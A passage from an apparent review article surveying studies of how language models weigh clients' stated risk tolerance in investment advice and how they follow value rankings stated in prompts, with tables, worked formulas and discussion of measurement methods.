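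The simple formula also leaves out future wages, so two clients can state the same risk tolerance and need very different portfolios. Suppose a 30-year-old with a risk aversion of 4 has $100,000 in savings and future wages worth $300,000 today, and the wages are about as safe as bonds. The formula applies to the combined $400,000 and puts about $154,000 in stocks, which is more than the client has saved, so all the savings should go into stocks. A retired client with the same savings and risk aversion but no future wages should hold 39% in stocks.

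Other things equal, though, a more tolerant client should still hold at least as much in stocks.

### How much weight the stated tolerance carries

In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles. They found the advice generally suitable for the investors' characteristics. Larger models responded to those characteristics more than smaller ones did.

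In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether models respond to much besides the client's stated risk tolerance. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients, varying age, income, savings, debt, investment timeline and other characteristics almost independently to separate their effects. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, such as index funds, Treasury bonds and savings accounts.

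For each type of asset, Ross and Lo fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the recommended percentage from the client's profile. They worked out how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction and scaled the contributions to add up to 1. Their measure of concentration is the sum of the squared contributions:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

Risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the characteristics' combined contribution to GPT-4o's stock recommendations. The concentration, which is the sum of the characteristics' squared shares, was 0.78, nearly all of it from risk tolerance (0.88² ≈ 0.77). It would be 0.1 if ten characteristics contributed equally and 1 if only one mattered. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The measure is informative only if the fitted model predicts the recommendations well, and here that model explained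 88% of their variation.

Ross and Lo report that the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models. Their detailed results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano fall within that range, but the weights for the other two models were lower.

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance, stocks | Weight of risk tolerance, bonds | Stocks, with required web search |
|---|---|---|---|
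| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | 51% |

Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many factors comes to depend on one or two. They argue that legal standards for suitable advice require an adviser to consider both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity for it, which depends on their resources, time horizon and need for cash. A client who calls themselves aggressive is willing to take risk, but may lack the capacity for it if they need the money in two years. Ross and Lo don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client.

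High concentration is not always a fault, though. An adviser who applied Merton's simple formula to clients with no future wages would base the stock share on risk aversion alone and have a concentration of 1. GPT-4o's recommendations for tax-advantaged accounts had a concentration of 0.70, mostly because they depended on whether the client had an education goal. That dependence is sensible because the product list included a college savings plan. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on stated risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate.

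Other evidence on whether models consider a client's capacity to bear risk is mixed. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write their own prompts and simulated a lifetime of following GPT-5.2's answers. The recommended stock share declined after age 45, consistent with standard theory on lifetime saving. But *One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models one portfolio problem in the languages of 21 countries and found that they did not use the household's balance sheet even when the prompt stated it.

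### Comparison with human advisers

In *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues asked professional and lay advisers what share of a described investor's portfolio should be in risky assets. Both groups broadly followed portfolio theory, but their recommendations also depended on the advisers' own characteristics and portfolios.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to clients' declared risk tolerance as human advisers' advice. This does not show that the model overreacted by a factor of three, because human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles and may respond too little. Choukhmane and colleagues add that the model's recommendations in that comparison varied considerably by chance.

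### Risk attitudes assigned to the model

Some researchers have the model itself play a person with a given risk attitude. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, told three 2024 models to answer a brokerage firm's questionnaire as a risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking person. Average risk scores were about 10, 20 and 37, respectively. One question asked directly how willing the respondent was to take risks, so part of the test only checked whether the models repeated what they had been told.

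*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) found that cautious and aggressive prompts moved small open models' questionnaire scores in the right direction. But putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help the models choose between gambles as a specific utility function would. Fine-tuning on such choices did help. Models trained with the better of two methods matched the target function's choices 85% to 98% of the time for most combinations of model and function. Prompts could therefore make these models more or less cautious but could not set a particular level of risk aversion.

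*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) used prompts that described people without stating their attitude to risk. When Llama 3 8B played people in their twenties with $10 to invest, it put an average of $6.51 in stocks, compared with $4.31 when it played people in their fifties. In a more complex set of gambles, its estimated attitude to risk hardly differed between age groups. The models in these tests were small or are now old, and playing an investor is a different task from advising one.

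### The same household with two answers

A client's stated risk tolerance deserves less weight if the client would give a different answer on another day. The Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households the same question about risk in 2007 and 2009. Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47.

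Bakshi and colleagues used these repeated answers to test seven models in October 2026. They drew 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets and wrote a profile of each, listing age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007. One client, for example, was 46, had a high school diploma and earned $43,000 a year, with a net worth of $219,000 and financial assets of $37,000. They gave each model every profile twice, changing only whether the prompt included the household's 2007 or 2009 answer to the risk question, and each time the model returned the percentage of financial assets to hold in stocks.

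The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share, which Bakshi and colleagues call the swing. As a control, they sent the same prompt twice for each of the first 200 households.

| Model | Swing, all households | Swing, households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 points | 24.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
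| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The first column is lower than the second because most households gave the same answer twice. For the 46-year-old client, a swing of 32 percentage points would move about $12,000 of the $37,000 into or out of stocks.

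Chance variation between replies cannot explain changes of this size, and wording made little difference. Bakshi and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three ways for the first 100 households. One version told the model that it was a fiduciary who must act in the client's best interest, another had clients describe themselves in the first person, and the third asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. These rewrites changed a model's swing by between −1.4 and +2.5 points, much less than wording changed some decisions in other tasks.

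The financial crisis of 2008 fell between the two interviews, so some households may really have changed their minds. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 171 people from a study in Basel and Berlin. These people had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10 twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. The swing was 11 to 18 points. These profiles contained little besides the rating, which may have made the models rely on it more.

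The team gave the models another 100 households at every rating from 0 to 10. The recommended stock share was 48 to 72 percentage points higher at 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash advised every client to hold no stocks, whatever their age or wealth. This advice takes the client's words literally, but Merton's formula always gives a positive stock share when stocks have a positive expected excess return, however high the risk aversion.

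The swing was about twice as large for households under 40 (20.4 points) as for those aged 60 and over (10.0). Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models also adjusted their advice more for each step on the scale when clients were younger, because the models limited older clients' stock holdings. This larger adjustment may be reasonable, since a small change in risk aversion can justify a large change in how savings are invested when a client's future wages are worth several times those savings. Poorer households also had larger swings, but after Bakshi and colleagues accounted for age, income and education, they could no longer detect an effect of wealth.

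### How much weight the answer deserves

Recommendations should still shift somewhat with a client's stated risk tolerance, because an unreliable answer still contains information. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for imperfect tests, can be used to calculate how much. It treats each answer as the person's true attitude plus random noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true attitudes, and Bakshi and colleagues estimate it at 0.47, the correlation between the two interviews.

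Now divide the variance of the answers into 100 units. True attitude accounts for 47 units and noise for 53. The facts in the profile, such as age and wealth, predict 21 units. Noise is random, so those 21 units must all belong to true attitude. The facts leave 79 units unexplained, of which 26 are attitude and 53 are noise. When a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, the part of the difference that reflects attitude is on average 26/79, or 0.33. In general,

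weight = (reliability − share explained by facts) / (1 − share explained by facts)

The adviser should start from the answer that the facts predict and move a third of the way towards the client's actual answer. Suppose the four statements are numbered from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk, and the facts predict 2. If the client chooses 3, the best estimate of the client's attitude is 2.33. If the client chooses 2 the next time, the estimate falls by a third of a level, to 2. An adviser who moves the stock share by 27 percentage points for each level of true attitude should therefore move it by 9 points for each level the client's answer changes.

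The last step requires knowing how strongly a model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer. Otherwise, the correction would discount the answer twice for any model that already discounts it. Bakshi and colleagues asked about the first 200 households again, adding a note that answers to this question are very reliable. Five models responded to the answer almost exactly as strongly as they had without the note. Claude Haiku 5.5's response without the note was 89% as strong as with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77% as strong, so these two may discount the answer somewhat by default. Under the correction, the response without the note should be only 33% as strong as with it. By this standard, the models responded 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly.

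That conclusion depends on five assumptions:

- The answer is true attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
- The noise is also unrelated to the facts in the profile.
- The recommended stock share rises in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
- The correlation between the two interviews measures the answer's reliability.
- A model's response when told that the answer is very reliable is its full response to attitude.

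The correlation understates reliability if some people really changed their attitude between 2007 and 2009. The table shows how such changes affect the result. The weights come from the formula, with the share explained by facts held at 0.21.

| Assumed reliability | Weight the answer deserves | Actual swing relative to the corrected swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (2007–09 interviews) | 0.33 | 2.4–3.3 times |
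| 0.57 (Basel and Berlin) | 0.46 | 1.8–2.4 times |
| 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.4–1.8 times |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1–1.5 times |

Bakshi and colleagues know of no single question with a reliability as high as 0.80. Even assuming that reliability, six models changed their recommendations by more than the correction allows, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's change was statistically compatible with the correction.

The straight-line assumption matters less. The four statements are not equally spaced, but when the team repeated the calculation on a continuous scale, the models' recommendations still moved 2.0 to 2.7 times too much.

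The assumption about the "very reliable" note is harder to check. The calculation would overstate the excess if a model ignored the note and kept discounting the answer, and understate it if the model treated the note as a request to give the answer extra weight. Bakshi and colleagues measured the swings of 10 to 16 points directly, so only the claim that the swings are too large depends on the assumptions.

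### Warning the model or asking the client

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that the client's answer is unreliable. Bakshi and colleagues added a note that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The note reduced the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. With the note, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing was 5.2 points, close to the 4.6 that the correction implies.

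The note also changed how much the models advised clients to hold in stocks. For clients unwilling to take any financial risk, the average recommendation rose from 4% without the note to 22% with it. For clients who had chosen the two riskiest statements, it fell by 6 to 8 points. The models gave more weight to age and moved everyone towards a standard, middling portfolio. For six of the models, the average recommendation across all clients rose by only 3 to 9 points, which hides the much larger change for the most cautious clients. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* therefore recommends testing models client by client rather than judging them only by their average recommendations.

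Asking more questions could make the measurement more reliable. If a client answered three equally good questions about the same attitude, the average answer would have a reliability of 0.73. In the earlier division of variance, averaging would cut the noise from 53 units to about 18 while the unexplained attitude stayed at 26, so the weight would rise from 0.33 to about 0.60. Bakshi and colleagues did not test this, but they did add three questions about specific investments to the Basel and Berlin profiles. The added questions reduced the swing for most models, but they also made the advice more alike across clients by about the same proportion and lowered the average stock share by 6 to 12 points.

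The note and the extra questions can't distinguish a client who ticked the wrong box from one who has changed their mind. A human adviser could ask. To test asking, Bakshi and colleagues showed the 2007 answers of 200 of the households as their previous answers. Each household's new answer either matched its previous one or was one level away. The adviser then asked a fixed question: which statement describes you now, and if it differs from last time, is that a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty?

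Each client then gave a scripted reply. Some confirmed that nothing had changed, some said they had misread the statements and their previous answer still held, and some said the change was deliberate. The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved, on average across the seven models, compared with the advice for the client whose answer had not changed.

| Method | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
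|---|---|---|
| Immediate advice | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Note that the answer is unreliable | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Clarifying question and reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

Without the question, the mistaken client and the client with a new attitude sent the same prompt, so the model could not treat them differently. The note roughly halved the change in the model's recommendation for both clients, which helped the first but hurt the second. The question nearly eliminated the unwanted change for the mistaken client and slightly increased the change for the client whose attitude really was new. Putting the question and reply in a single prompt instead of a conversation worked almost as well (2.0 and 36.2 points), so the benefit came from the information in the reply.

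This test was easy because each scripted client stated clearly which answer was right and why, and the model only had to follow it. Real clients may not know whether their attitude has changed, and a new client has no earlier answer to compare. The test also supplied the question, whereas a deployed adviser would have to recognise when to ask. Small models often failed to detect a missing cost in the eight-framings study, so a model may also fail to detect a doubtful answer. Ross and Lo cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which language-model advisers were as good as people at eliciting clients' preferences, but gave poor advice when they got those preferences wrong.

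### Correcting an error or overriding the client

One argument for discounting what a client says about risk is that many of the answers are partly mistakes, and advice that closely follows a mistaken answer doesn't benefit the client. Merton's formula gives some support to the higher stock allocation for cautious clients. With the same return and volatility as before, holding 4% in stocks implies a risk aversion of about 39, and holding 22% implies about 7. A client with a risk aversion of 39 would give up most of the 10% at stake to avoid the coin toss, which is extreme even for a cautious person.

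The argument against it is that clients should be the ones to say how much risk they are willing to take. Age, income and wealth show how much risk someone can bear, but not how much they want. If stocks fell by 40%, a client with 22% in stocks would lose nearly 9% of their savings, compared with less than 2% for a client with 4% in stocks. Someone who had said they would take no financial risk could reasonably object to the larger loss, and statistics about how often other people change their answers would be a weak response.

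This objection also applies to a more exact discount than the note. Suppose the facts about a client predict an answer of 1.7 on the four-level scale, but the client chooses 1, for no risk. The reliability correction then estimates the client's attitude at about 1.5. At 25 percentage points per level, that raises the recommended stock share by about 12 points. The correction is more accurate on average across many such clients, but it gives the wrong advice to those who meant what they said.

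Bakshi and colleagues argue that one answer is not enough to identify these clients, and they favour gathering more information from the client over trusting the client less. If a company does discount answers, they recommend using ordinary software instead of the prompt, so that staff can check and explain the calculation. The client can then see the adjusted figure and reject it, which is harder when a sentence hidden in the prompt has already changed the advice.

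## Rankings of values stated in the prompt

A client's risk tolerance concerns a single quantity, but a prompt can also rank several values, for example by telling a hospital's model that patients' safety comes before their autonomy. Yamin and colleagues could use numerical cost ratios to calculate how far triage choices should move, but a ranking of values usually doesn't allow that calculation.

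### Strict and weighted rankings

Suppose option A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.3 on autonomy, while option B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Under a strict ranking with safety first, autonomy matters only when two options are equally safe, so A ranks higher. A would still rank higher if its safety score were 0.61.

Under a weighted ranking, the model multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. If w is the share of the weight on safety, A wins when

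0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w)

A gains 0.3 in safety and loses 0.5 in autonomy, so the condition becomes 0.3w > 0.5(1 − w), or w > 0.625.

| Weight on safety | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| 60% | 0.66 | 0.68 | B |
| 62.5% | 0.675 | 0.675 | tie |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.66 | A |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |

"Safety matters more than autonomy" implies only that safety has more than half of the weight. A model could follow this instruction by giving safety 60% of the weight and choosing B, or by giving it 70% and choosing A.

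The same sentence is enough to decide easier cases. If A scored 0.6 on autonomy, it would lose only 0.2 on that value and would win at any safety weight above 40%. With two values, the ranking alone suffices whenever the safer option gains at least as much safety as it loses autonomy.

The effect of a weight also depends on how the scores are defined. If the hospital measured autonomy on a scale half as wide, A would score 0.25 lower on autonomy instead of 0.5 lower, and it would win at any safety weight above 45%. Even "give safety 60% of the weight" is therefore incomplete unless the prompt explains what a full point of each value means.

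### Inferring a ranking from choices

A stated ranking rarely determines the right answer, so researchers often infer a ranking from a model's choices and compare it with the one they wanted. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2025) describes ConflictScope, a program for doing this. The experimenter supplies a list of values, and a language model writes scenarios in which two of them conflict. The model under test then receives a message written as if by a user in that scenario, and its reply is counted as support for one of the two values. The results for all the pairs give a ranking of the whole list.

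The inferred rankings shifted from protective values, such as harmlessness, in multiple-choice questions towards personal values, such as the user's autonomy, in open-ended replies. A company that checked its assistant with multiple-choice questions could therefore overestimate how protective it would be in conversation. Putting a detailed ordering of the values in the system prompt improved alignment with the target ranking by 14%, which the team calls moderate success.

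Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, inferred rankings from 50 clinical dilemmas without stating any priority. Each dilemma offers two medically reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. The recommendations are labelled +1, 0 or −1 on autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The method subtracts one recommendation's labels from the other's and looks for the weights that best explain the choices:

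log-odds of choosing the first option = sum of (weight × difference in labels)

For example, suppose the first option is one point better on nonmaleficence and two points worse on autonomy. If the weights are 0.4 for nonmaleficence and 0.3 for autonomy, the log-odds of choosing that option are 0.4 − (2 × 0.3) = −0.2, so the model should choose it about 45% of the time.

Chandak and colleagues then converted each set of weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy's share was 43.7% for a panel of 25 physicians, but only 6% to 13% for four of the twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Like the default trade-off in triage, a model's shares describe how it weighs values by default. A prompt that ranks autonomy first would have to greatly increase the weight those four models give it.

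The shares also depend on the labels. When other physicians relabelled the cases, 70% of their labels matched the originals. Recalculating the rankings from the same choices with the new labels kept the top value the same for six of the twelve models and the full order the same for only two. Experimenters should therefore be cautious about saying that a model "ranks autonomy third". Comparing a model's choices with and without an instruction is safer, because any labelling errors apply to both sets of choices.

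A model's choices are better evidence of how it ranks values than its explanations are. The models usually discussed values on both sides of a dilemma, but in 82% of cases they typically gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. A model may discuss autonomy at length and still almost never choose the option that favors it.

### Triage by a stated attribute

Researchers can also get a clear right answer by stating one attribute at a time and labeling each option as high or low on it. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, did this with 62 triage scenarios and six attributes, including fairness, risk aversion and utilitarianism. Their prompts defined an attribute and told the model to decide as someone high or low on it.

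In one scenario, a medic has six casualties and only an inexperienced colleague to help. The medic can share all six with the colleague, giving everyone a moderate chance of survival, or treat three alone and leave three to the colleague, giving the first group a high chance and the second a low one. Hu and colleagues label the split as highly risk-averse, which fits their definition of risk aversion as a preference for less variable outcomes. If sharing gives every patient a 50% chance and splitting gives three patients 90% and the other three 10%, three survive on average either way, but the standard deviation is 1.2 survivors for sharing and 0.7 for the split. A doctor could just as reasonably think that a risk-averse medic would share all six to avoid leaving anyone with a 10% chance.

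Llama 2 13B chose the split when told to be risk-averse, but its explanation was that treating all six together would probably lower overall survival. This reason concerns the average outcome rather than variation in outcomes, so the answer counted as correct even though risk aversion may not have been the reason for it.

Without an attribute in the prompt, Llama 2 13B's choices matched the "high" label 49% of the time and the "low" label 51%. With the attribute stated, they matched 80% of the time when the prompt said "high" and 76% when it said "low". Falcon 7B did slightly worse with the attribute stated than without it. Hu and colleagues also sampled five answers under the requested prompt and five under its opposite, and counted each answer under the opposite prompt as a vote against the choice it gave. This raised Llama 2 13B's scores to 83% for "high" and 86% for "low".

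*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer open models. The table gives the share of choices that matched the stated level of fairness or risk aversion. A model that ignored the instruction would match about 50% of the time.

| Model | Fairness | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.7% | 87.5% |
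| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 62.5% |

The original dataset has only six scenarios for fairness and eight for risk aversion. Each scenario is tested at both levels, so one decision changes a model's score by 8.3 points on fairness and 6.3 points on risk aversion. Mistral's lead over the much larger Qwen model on fairness is equal to one decision.

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expanded the dataset to 200 examples and found that models followed "high" instructions far more often than "low" ones. Part of this difference comes from the models' defaults. GPT-4o already chose the "high" option in 85.5% of cases with no attribute stated, so a score of 88% after the "high" instruction is weak evidence that the instruction changed its choices.

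A fairer measure adds the two scores and subtracts 100. A model that ignores the attribute makes the same choice both times and is right once, so its scores add up to 100%. The result is the share of scenarios in which the instruction switched the choice the right way, minus the share in which it switched the choice the wrong way. The last column below shows this measure for GPT-4o.

| Prompt | Matched when told "high" | Matched when told "low" | Net share switched correctly |
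|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute stated | 85.5% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Attribute stated, direct answer | 88.0% | 22.0% | 10% |
| Attribute stated, step-by-step reasoning | 87.0% | 47.0% | 34% |
| DecisionFlow | 90.5% | 68.0% | 58.5% |

(Chen and colleagues also report 49.5% instead of 47% for step-by-step reasoning, which would make the net share 36.5%.)

DecisionFlow makes the model list the relevant facts about each option, weight them by their importance to the stated attribute, drop the least relevant and add up the rest. For a "high fairness" instruction, the model should keep the severity of the injuries and drop the patients' social status. The model still makes the final comparison itself. In one case, it calculated 1.26 for one option and 1.17 for the other, then chose the lower-scoring one.

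Using ordinary software to make the final choice would avoid that mistake. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model only scores each option on each value, and a fixed rule then picks the option closest to a target profile. With a target of 1.0 for safety and 0.5 for autonomy, the earlier option A is closer (a distance of 0.22, against 0.50 for B). With a target of 0.7 and 0.6, B is closer (0.22, against 0.36 for A). Both targets put safety above autonomy, so a ranking alone does not determine the choice, and the user still has to choose the numbers. The rule also penalizes overshooting a target as much as falling short of it, which suits a profile of someone's views better than a goal such as safety.

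In an earlier test, reported in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) asked three models to decide which of two patients to see first according to the quality-adjusted life years each would gain. Kohane scored 200 such decisions against one clinician's ordinary judgement, and agreement was close to chance (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the clinician had not ranked patients by life years, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly could also have scored badly. GPT-4o's three runs agreed completely under the instruction, which suggests that it was applying some rule consistently.

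These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. But the problems with labels, defaults and scoring would arise with any model.

### Grading the strength of several values

A prompt can also state how strongly a value should count. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VALUEFLOW* with ten models, 32 values and 500 questions and moral scenarios. They told each model to answer as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value.

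To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues had a judge model rank each reply among five texts of known strength, and repeat this three times. The reply's positions in the rankings determined its score, from −10 to 10. The researchers preferred rankings to direct ratings because different judge models disagreed less often about whether a text supported or opposed a value. They disagreed on 29% of texts with rankings, compared with 48% with ratings.

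Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most in both directions. Gemma 3 was also the judge, so its own result calls for some caution. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted least, and they stayed close to their defaults on benevolence even when told to reject it strongly. The shifts also varied by value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, while hedonism rose when requested but was hard to lower. Security started high and had little room to rise.

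When a prompt stated two similar values, their effects were roughly additive, and asking for more of one than the other changed the balance as intended. The models tended to favour one value when the two were opposed. For example, when told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, they often lowered one sharply and the other only a little.

Kim and colleagues then set five values at once, one at +2, two at +1, one at −1 and one at −2. The value at +2 largely determined the result, and the negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. If this carries over to rankings, a model given a prompt that ranks five priorities may mainly follow the first.

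These scores measure the values a text expresses, which may not match the option it recommends. A reply could discuss safety more and still recommend B. A separate test comes closer to measuring choices. The team built value profiles of 22 demographic groups, put them in the prompt and had three models predict each group's most common answer to survey questions. Average accuracy was 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points higher than when the prompt only named the group. These gains are much smaller than the shifts in expressed values might suggest, although a profile can also fail to improve accuracy because values do not fully predict a group's opinions.

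### Side effects on other values

Strengthening one value may change others that the user never mentioned. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) tested four models for such effects, using 29,568 combinations of a scenario, a value and an action. The models rated the actions before and after Chen and Shen steered them with two, four or eight examples in the prompt, not with a stated ranking. Chen and Shen then converted the ratings into scores from −1 to 1 for ten broad values.

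The effect on the targeted value varied widely. Suppressing hedonism produced a gain of 0.65 to 0.83 in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but at most 0.06 in GPT-4o-mini. Attempts to suppress stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement) in GPT-4o-mini produced negative gains, from −0.11 to −0.18, which Chen and Shen count as failures.

Chen and Shen measure side effects with an "alignment tax" based on correlations between values. The tax is higher when values move together, as when steering lowers two values in the same scenarios and leaves both unchanged in others. Across all the prompt experiments, the tax was between 0.09 and 0.15. The printed formula would give at least 1 if it included each value's perfect correlation with itself, so they presumably left those correlations out. In that case, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between two different values.

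The tax was also about the same whether or not steering worked. The tax was 0.13 when Gemini's gain on hedonism was 0.83, and 0.14 when GPT-4o-mini's was 0.02. Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different taxes, and they found that conformity, tradition and security often moved most with other values. But if the tax barely depends on the gain, much of it may come from background variation in the ratings rather than from strengthening the target value.

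A correlation can also miss a side effect that is the same in every scenario. If an instruction always lowered autonomy by 0.1, that change would not correlate with anything and would add nothing to the tax. Chen and Shen also define a simpler measure that captures this effect, the average change in another value divided by the target's gain. If safety is the target and rises by 0.5 while autonomy falls by 0.1, the measure is −0.2. This is more useful for a hospital that ranks safety first, because it shows how much autonomy patients lose on average.

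### Abstract questionnaires and concrete conflicts

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, give reasons not to rely on the easiest way to check whether a model has adopted a ranking, which is to ask it how important each value is. They had ten models answer a 40-item questionnaire about ten basic values, then questions in which two values conflicted, such as one about a government plan for mass surveillance, which sets security against self-direction. A judge model scored how much each reply supported a value.

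The relative importance of the values changed between the two settings. When the models faced concrete conflicts, conformity and power fell in nine of the ten, and universalism (concern for all people and nature) fell in eight. Benevolence and tradition rose in all ten. Conformity changed the most, by an average of one point on a six-point scale.

Some of this may come from the design, which pairs each value with only certain others. Universalism is always paired with power or achievement, and tradition with self-direction, stimulation or hedonism. A value's score can therefore depend on these pairings and the scenarios chosen for them, even if the model's priorities are stable. Either way, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing the conflicts that a product will face.

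Explicit instructions had a strong effect in the same study. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone governed by "a single supreme principle", which was one of the ten values. The named value came first in all 20 tests, although two of the values had been first already. Power, for example, rose to first from ninth place in GPT-5.2 and tenth in Qwen3-Max. This is a much clearer success than the 14% improvement in ConflictScope, but the task was also easier, because the models only had to put one value first, the prompt described it in extreme terms, and the test did not cover the order of the other nine.

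Other parts of a prompt can counteract a ranking. When Zhang and colleagues described an emergency and demanded an immediate choice, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. A prompt that ranks autonomy first but also stresses that lives are at stake may therefore give mixed results.

To test whether a model follows a ranking of values, an experimenter should present the same concrete conflicts with no ranking, with the intended ranking and with its reverse. In some of the conflicts, the model's default choice should go against the ranking it is given, since otherwise the model can pass without changing its choices. The experimenter should also balance the order of the options, which can sway choices in moral dilemmas.

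Varying the size of the trade-off would show what kind of ranking the model applies. Suppose A is always 0.3 safer than B, and its loss of autonomy increases from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. A and B tie when safety has 25%, 50%, 62.5% and 75% of the weight, respectively. A model that chooses A at a loss of 0.3 but B at 0.5 is acting as if safety had between 50% and 62.5% of the weight, which is consistent with "safety matters more". If the prompt had said that autonomy should only break ties, choosing B at 0.5 would be an error.
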